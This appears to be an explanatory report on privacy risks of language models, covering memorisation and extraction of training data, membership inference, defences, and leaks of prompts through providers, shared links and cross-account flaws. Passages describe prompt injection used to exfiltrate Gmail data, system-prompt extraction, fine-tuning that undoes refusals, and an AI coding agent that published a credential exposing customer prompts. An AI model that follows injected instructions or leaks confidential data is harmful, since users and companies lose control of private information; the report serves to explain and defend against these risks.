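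Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that such tests overstate memorisation. If the prompt contains a person's name and employer, a model can often guess the email address. They therefore measured how much of each answer already appeared in the prompt, using the longest string of characters the two had in common:

$$c = \frac{\text{length of longest shared string}}{\text{length of the answer}}$$

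One study tested multilingual models with up to 13 billion weights in 32 languages. The largest model correctly completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. The email addresses it got right overlapped with the prompt by 90% on average, compared with 50% for those it got wrong. Many of the correct phone numbers came after a nearly identical number, such as the same office's fax line. Among items with little overlap, the success rate was almost zero.

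This is a good reason to discount part of the 20% that Subramani and colleagues found for email addresses. But a model can memorise an address that resembles its owner's name, so not every easy item was necessarily a guess. The two studies also used different models and training data. A correct guess can be as unwelcome to the address's owner as a memorised address, but removing the address from the training data wouldn't prevent a correct guess.

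Random strings avoid this problem because a model can't guess them. GPT-2 reproduced several 128-bit identifiers, each found in only one training document. Passwords and API keys are often random too, so a model could presumably memorise them. But GPT-2 saw each identifier more than once, because OpenAI trained it on the whole collection about 12 times, and a single document could also contain the identifier many times. Developers commonly train newer models on most of their data only once.

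How much an attacker can extract also depends on what they already know. Wei and colleagues inserted made-up biographies into training data and tested whether the model could pick out a missing detail, such as the person's university. When a biography had appeared 16 times and the attacker supplied the rest of it, one model was right almost every time. It was much less accurate when given only the name. For real people, Luo and colleagues found that prompts built around a name or similar details produced the right email address in at most 0.06% of attempts.

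An attacker who will accept anyone's data has an easier task than one who wants a particular person's. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports recovering more than 10,000 different training passages from ChatGPT for about $200. The attack didn't target particular documents, so it would be a poor way to find one person's address.

### Membership inference

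Researchers usually report the success of membership inference as an AUC. This is the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a random text from the training set than to a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

One of the strongest ways to test whether a text was in a model's training data is to train many reference models, some with the text and some without it. The attacker then measures how well the target model predicts the text and checks which group it matches more closely. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to test this method in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. Under realistic training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7. Few attackers could afford to train that many models, and the largest model the researchers attacked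 had only about a billion weights.

Repetition makes membership inference much easier. In the Hubble experiment, simpler attacks on biographies reached an AUC of 0.57 when the text appeared once, 0.69 when it appeared four times, 0.90 when it appeared 16 times and 1.0 when it appeared 64 times.

Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could identify a text as training data and how easily they could extract it from the model. A company therefore can't treat a failure to identify a document as proof that its model won't repeat it, or treat a failure to extract a document as proof that it can't be identified as training data.

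The risk is greater when a company fine-tunes a model, meaning it trains the model further on a smaller collection of text, such as the company's own records. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports that an attack designed to identify training texts achieved an AUC of 0.74 on a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.77 on the 70B version. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of texts from outside the training data, the attack on the 8B model identified 12.4% of the training texts.

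### Cleaning the training data

Removing duplicates addresses the main cause of memorisation and saves the developer from training repeatedly on the same text. But repeated passages are difficult to find in hundreds of gigabytes of data, and Carlini and colleagues found that models memorised some text that appeared only a few times. Removing duplicates can also fail to prevent memorisation when the copies are reworded. When Wei and colleagues trained a model on differently worded versions of the same biography, the model could still reveal the person's details.

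Developers can also delete personal details before training, but these are hard to recognise. A detector built by Subramani and colleagues flagged about 1.28 million possible phone numbers in the Pile, of which they estimate only 278,000 were real. Deleting every match would remove about a million harmless numbers, such as product codes. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that removing identifiers reduces leakage from fine-tuned models but doesn't necessarily end it.

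Wei and colleagues also suggest using a larger training set, so that sensitive text makes up a smaller share of it, and placing sensitive text early in training. Training on more data takes more computing power. Changing the order takes less, but the developer has to know which text is sensitive, and could then often just remove it.

### Output filters and unlearning

An output filter compares the model's answer with protected text and blocks close matches. It needs no retraining, but it can block legitimate quotations. The memorised text stays in the weights, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter. Even on commercial services, Ahmed and colleagues could often make hundreds of requests for more of a book before a filter stopped them, if one did at all.

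Training a model to refuse has a similar limit. Liu and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that after fine-tuning, models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books, text that their weights already contained.

Unlearning is an attempt to remove a passage from a finished model by adjusting its weights. Retraining the model without the passage is certain to remove it, but is extremely expensive for a large model. Stanford AI Lab tested three unlearning methods on 90 memorised passages. The models no longer completed the original prompts, but slightly different prompts recovered 10 to 15 more tokens of the memorised text. Wei and colleagues tried three methods on their biographies and book passages, and all three also damaged the model's memory of similar texts that it was supposed to keep.

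### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can affect the finished model. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that differ in one record, and let $M$ be the training method, which involves some randomness. The method is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(M(D') \in S) + \delta$$

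$\varepsilon$ (epsilon) measures the possible loss of privacy, and $\delta$ is a very small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. If both are zero, the record has no effect. If $\varepsilon = 1$, including the record can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from $\delta$.

Differential privacy also limits membership inference. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of records outside the training set can correctly identify at most 2.7% of the records in it. The attack on the fine-tuned Llama model identified 12.4%.

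Differentially private training typically limits how much each record can change the model's weights and then adds random noise. The noise hides individual records, but also rare facts that the developer would like the model to learn. Carlini and colleagues report that such training takes longer and usually produces a less accurate model, and that the developers of GPT-2 and GPT-3 did not use it.

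The guarantee also weakens when the same information appears in several records. For $k$ records, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, it rises from 2.7 for one record to 148 for five and about 22,000 for ten, which is practically no protection. Differential privacy therefore works best where each person has one record, as in a hospital's patient files. It gives little protection to a novel that thousands of websites quote, so developers would still have to remove duplicates.

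### The legal status of memorised text

Courts have not settled whether a model that has memorised a book is itself a copy of the book. In the United States, judges in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* found in 2025 that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, within limits. Ahmed and colleagues note that the plaintiffs in neither case had shown that the models could output substantial parts of their books. In a case that the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI, a German court found that both the output and the memorised text inside the model can infringe copyright. OpenAI appealed.

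Technical papers on memorisation disagree less about how models work than about what to call a copy. Hayes and colleagues wrote in 2024 that models don't "contain" exact copies of their training data, but can generate close copies when given suitable instructions. A. Feder Cooper, an author of that paper, wrote with colleagues in 2025 that memorised text is copied inside the weights.

Whether a model is legally a copy of the works it has memorised could matter, because US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies. Cooper and colleagues point out that a model could still qualify for fair use even if it is a copy. Their results also make it harder for a few authors to sue on behalf of all, since a model may have memorised one author's book and almost nothing of another's.

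The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to see their personal data and to have it corrected or erased. If a regulator or court decides that a model's weights hold someone's personal data, the developer may have to erase it. Current unlearning methods can't do that reliably, and retraining the model for every request would be impractical.

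## Leaks of what people and companies give to a model

A model rarely memorises a passage that appears only once in its training data. A document that someone gives to a chatbot is at more immediate risk, because ordinary software stores it, copies it and sends it from one company to another. If the office worker pastes a confidential supplier contract into a chatbot for a summary, an intruder, an employee or a reseller could read the copy on a server, and the developer could reuse it for training. The worker could make it public through a shared link, a software fault could show it to another user, or an assistant could reveal it to a colleague who shouldn't see it. All of these leaks can happen without prompt injection, which attackers can also use to steal such data.

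### What people paste into chatbots

In 2023, shortly after Samsung let engineers in its chip business use ChatGPT, some of them pasted in confidential source code, and one submitted a record of an internal meeting. There is no public evidence that an outsider obtained any of it. But the material was on OpenAI's servers, where Samsung couldn't easily delete it, and Samsung soon banned staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools on its devices.

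Other companies' staff do the same. Axios' *Workers are spilling secrets to chatbots* (2025) reports that Harmonic Security found sensitive data in 4.4% of a million prompts and 22% of 20,000 uploaded files from April to June 2025. SecurityBrief US's *ChatGPT drives bulk of enterprise generative AI data risk* (2026) reports that in Harmonic's analysis of 22.4 million prompts from all of 2025, ChatGPT received 43.9% of the prompts but accounted for 71.2% of "data exposures". An exposure means that somebody submitted sensitive data, not that an outsider obtained it. Harmonic sells tools for controlling what staff submit, so it benefits from a broad definition of "sensitive".

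### The companies that handle a prompt

A company that offers a chatbot often doesn't run the model itself. It may pay an inference provider, which runs models on its own servers for other businesses. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a breach at one such provider, Fireworks AI, that exposed some conversations with the AI assistant in Notion, a note-taking product. The affected users were Notion's customers and may never have heard of Fireworks.

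A prompt can pass through other companies on its way to the one running the model. The gateway OpenRouter, for example, passes its customers' requests to a pool of providers. Encryption protects a prompt between companies, but each company has to decrypt it before passing it on. Every company in the chain can therefore read the whole prompt and the answer, as *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) points out.

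A provider can also leak stored data without a sophisticated attack. Vyro AI, whose chatbot and image apps had over 150 million downloads, left a database server unprotected on the open internet, according to Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025).

### The Dragos study

Customers normally can't see what happens to a prompt after they send it. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports an unusually large attempt to find out. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and login credentials that nobody had a legitimate reason to use.

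Security specialists call such markers canary tokens. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that some were real keys to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, but opened only empty accounts that recorded every login. Because each canary token appeared in only one prompt, the researchers could tell from its use which prompt someone had read, and which model, route and privacy setting were involved.

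Several different groups used the planted secrets:

| Who had them | How they got them | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders at three providers | Copied customers' requests | Tested the keys and searched for more credentials |
| Sellers on an inference marketplace | Offered the lowest prices and logged the requests they received | Opened links and tried passwords by hand |
| A Chinese AI lab | Received prompts from customers and from US companies that resell its models | Fetched the links in more than half of the prompts |

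Intruders stole requests sent to three language model providers, and none of the providers knew until Dragos told them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). In the largest breach, the intruder took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, including about 200 AWS keys. A single rented server used secrets from two of the providers, so one attacker had apparently broken into both. Real customers' requests went through the same systems, so the intruders almost certainly copied those too.

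Some of the stolen requests had a setting called Zero Data Retention, under which a provider promises not to store prompts and answers after processing them. In the largest breach, some stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the intruder was copying requests as they arrived, in which case Zero Data Retention could not have protected them.

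### Which services the study implicates

Dragos hasn't named the three providers. On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints, the access points for particular models. It didn't name the providers either, and KBY Technologies notes that they may not be the same three. Some endpoints lost their status only as a precaution, and the study found no breach of OpenRouter itself.

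OpenRouter links to statements by the providers Novita, Phala and Together AI, of which Together AI's is the most informative. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had collected samples of customers' prompts for software testing. One of its AI coding agents then published a credential that gave access to the samples, and an intruder downloaded them, including five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

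The Chinese lab also remains unnamed, but the Chinese company MiniMax has acknowledged similar behaviour. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* reports MiniMax's explanation that its security system extracted links from some requests, stored the links in logs and opened some of them automatically. Some of these requests were marked ZDR (zero data retention). MiniMax says it has deleted the links and turned the system off on the routes it has confirmed. It found no sign that prompts or answers had otherwise reached third parties.

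### What canary tokens can't show

If someone uses a planted key, that is strong evidence of theft, because nobody would guess one by chance. A visit to a planted link is weaker evidence, because a security scanner may open links automatically to check for malware, without anyone reading the prompt. If the scanner stores the link, that still breaks a promise not to keep data, but it is less serious than an intruder trying stolen passwords.

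One link provides evidence of more than scanning. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent the prompt, someone posted the link it contained in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the link's first eight characters. The Hacker News concludes that whoever posted the link was reading a stored copy of the whole prompt, but they could also have found the full link in a log that didn't include the rest of the prompt.

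The study also can't detect a thief who copies prompts and never uses the secrets. Suppose a provider leaks $n$ marked prompts and the thief tries each secret with probability $u$. If the thief decides independently each time, the chance that the researchers notice nothing is

$$(1-u)^n$$

If 50 prompts leak and the thief tries 1% of the secrets, the chance that no alarm goes off is about 61%. A provider that has seen no alarms could therefore still have an intruder, especially one who wants business documents instead of passwords.

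The results also don't show what share of all prompts leak. The couple of hundred stolen keys equal about 0.01% of the two million prompts, but Dragos chose which services to test and when. The rate during those periods in October was probably close to 100% for customers of the provider in the largest breach.

### Reuse for testing and training

The Together AI case shows how reusing customers' data can put it at risk. The company says it was authorised to collect the samples, but they were then in a separate private repository, and a mistake in an unrelated software project exposed them.

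Training also creates copies of conversations. Many providers of consumer chatbots train models on conversations unless the user opts out, while business agreements usually rule this out. Even if no future model repeats the worker's contract, employees or contractors who prepare the training data could read it, or an intruder could steal the data. Opting out doesn't remove this danger, because a provider may still store conversations for other purposes.

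### Shared links

In the summer of 2025, thousands of ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google's search results. TechRound mentions one about managing depression without medication and another about drafting a resignation letter. The users had created links to share these conversations. The links led to public pages with no login or expiry date, which search engines could index.

OpenAI said at the time that users had also ticked a box to let search engines find the conversation. Some probably thought they were only sending the link to a friend. OpenAI withdrew the option and worked with search engines to remove the pages from their results, but this doesn't delete any copies that other people have already made.

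### Another user's session

Services with millions of users rely on software to keep accounts separate. In March 2023, without any attack on the service, a bug briefly let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations.

Check Point Research revealed a more serious flaw in September 2026. ChatGPT runs code in a container, a closed-off environment for each account. medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) explains that containers belonging to different accounts could reach the same internal service for software packages, where each could leave notes that the others could read. In a test, the researchers used this to get a victim's Gmail data into an attacker's session. They could also reach conversations and files, while the victim saw a normal answer. OpenAI has since shut down the internal service.

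This was partly a prompt injection attack. Divya (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts* that the attacker first had to get instructions into the victim's session, for instance through a shared conversation. But the data got out through a conventional failure to separate accounts, which a developer can fix completely.

A flaw reported in October let researchers at Parameter Labs create a shared ChatGPT link that exposed the private data of any signed-in user who opened it (Willison, 2026, *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*). The link could also take actions in that user's name. The attack needed no instructions to the model, because the fault was in how the website displayed interactive content. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid the researchers $5,000.

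### Assistants with access to too many files

A company's assistant can leak a document to employees who were not meant to see it. Suppose a worker saves a supplier contract in a folder that every employee can open but almost nobody knows about. When a colleague asks the assistant what the company pays its suppliers, the assistant's search program finds the contract and the model quotes it.

An AI assistant makes existing mistakes in a company's file permissions much easier to exploit, even by accident. Business Insider reported in 2024 that some Microsoft customers had found that Copilot let employees read human resources documents and executives' emails this way.

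### Secrets in system prompts

A developer may also put confidential information in the system prompt. The instructions for an online shop's assistant might include a database password and the largest discount it may offer. The developer can tell the model never to reveal these, but models don't follow such rules reliably, and a user can keep trying to extract them.

Akamai, which sells protection for AI applications, finds that assistants often block direct requests for sensitive data but answer harmless-looking questions about their abilities, limits and tools. These answers can help an attacker design a prompt injection for that application. A filter that looks for the exact wording of the system prompt wouldn't catch them, because the model can paraphrase.

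Developers should therefore write system prompts assuming that users will read them. The software that connects to the database can store the password without showing it to the model, and the checkout program can enforce the discount limit. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps, which would be unsafe if they contained secrets.

### When sharing information counts as a leak

The worker deliberately gave her contract to a chatbot company, so it isn't obvious which later uses count as leaks. One way to decide is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, under which a flow of information violates privacy if it breaks the norms of the setting where people shared it. The theory describes each flow by five things: who the information is about, what kind it is, who sends it, who receives it, and on what condition. For example, a patient may share a diagnosis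 with a doctor in confidence, but the doctor may not pass it on to the patient's employer.

| Information | Expected flow | Actual flow |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung's source code | Between authorised colleagues | To OpenAI, without the company's approval |
| Shared ChatGPT conversation | To the people who received the link | To anyone using a search engine |
| Prompt sent to a marketplace | To a provider that uses it to produce an answer | To a seller who keeps it and tries the passwords |
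| Human resources file | To staff who handle personnel matters | To any employee who asks the assistant |

The theory explains why Samsung could have suffered a leak even if no criminal ever saw its code. If Samsung had approved the tool and signed a suitable contract, sending the same code to the same servers might have been acceptable. The theory is less helpful where people haven't agreed on the norms. Someone may treat a chatbot like a diary while the chatbot's owner treats the conversations as product data. Describing the flow then shows what they disagree about, but not who is right.

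Models also have to judge what to keep private when they write to people. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested this with scenarios such as summarising a meeting without revealing a secret to the wrong person. GPT-4 revealed private information in 39% of cases where people would have withheld it, and ChatGPT did so in 57%.

Those models are now obsolete. OpenAI's more recent tests of its confirmation policy can't be compared directly with the 2023 results, because they concerned permissions more than social norms. But they show that a current model still sometimes sends data where it shouldn't, even without an attacker.

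### The sale of Character.AI's user data

Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Forty-two state attorneys general moved to block the sale of its users' conversations, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company said that the service will keep running and that user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

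In terms of contextual integrity, the sale changes who receives the information, but not the information itself or the people it concerns. The best argument for the transfer is that the new owner has the same role as the old one. On this view, users gave their messages to whoever ran the service, and they may want their AI companions to remember earlier conversations. The sale would then resemble a medical practice passing its patient records to the doctor who takes over the practice.

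The argument against letting a bankrupt company sell users' messages is that people shared intimate material to have a conversation, not to give the company something to sell. Privacy policies commonly allow data transfers when a business changes hands, but few people read them, so a legal sale may still not be what users expected. The messages can also contain details about friends and relatives who never agreed to share them.

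I think the answer depends mainly on how the buyer uses the messages. Continuing the same conversations fits the original purpose fairly well, but advertising or training an unrelated model does not. Asking each user before the transfer would remove much of the doubt, though it would probably make the data less valuable. Leaving out minors' accounts is sensible, but it may miss children who gave a false age and messages that adults wrote before they turned 18.

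### Retention limits and contracts

A retention limit reduces how much an intruder can find. Suppose a company sends $r$ prompts a day, the provider keeps them for $T$ days, and an intruder copies everything stored and then everything that arrives for the next $W$ days. The number of stolen prompts is

$$r(T + W)$$

Take a company that sends 1,000 prompts a day:

| Length of intrusion | Stolen with 30-day retention | Stolen with no retention | Reduction |
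|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 32,000 | 2,000 | 94% |
| 120 days | 150,000 | 120,000 | 20% |

Deleting prompts immediately is very effective against a brief break-in but much less effective against an intruder who stays for months, as Dragos says some did. It also works only if the provider deletes the prompts as promised.

Contracts can forbid training on prompts, set a deletion date and require the provider to report a breach. But a contract binds only the company that signs it, and that company may pass the prompt to others. Dragos recommends choosing the providers yourself and avoiding marketplaces of resellers. Buying directly from the company that runs the model means fewer companies could leak the prompt, although that company can still suffer a breach.

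### Access controls, local models and redaction

To stop an assistant from revealing files to the wrong colleague, the search program should check the permissions of the person asking before it puts anything into the context window. Telling the model to keep a file confidential is a much weaker protection, for the same reason that such an instruction can't reliably protect a system prompt. The check depends on correct permissions, so the company has to find folders that too many people can open and restrict access to them.

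Running an open model on the company's own computers keeps prompts away from outside providers. The cheapest complete machine Dragos lists for this costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks self-hosting makes sense for most teams only for the most sensitive work. Some local programs can also send requests to a cloud service, so users need to check which mode they are using.

Some providers offer confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data even from the server's operator. But NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes how an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran the models, and could have watched requests on one server, including those in confidential mode. A company that runs SGLang on its own machines would need to fix the same flaw.

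Redaction means removing sensitive details from a prompt before sending it. It works well for passwords and API keys, which are rarely relevant to the request. Names and account numbers are harder to detect reliably, but software can often replace them with labels and restore them in the answer. Redaction works badly for the worker's contract, because the prices and conditions that make it confidential are also what she wants the model to summarise. Once a competitor learns what her company pays a supplier, the company can't undo the leak as it could by cancelling a password. For a document like that, the company has to decide whether to trust the provider with the full text or keep the work on its own machines.
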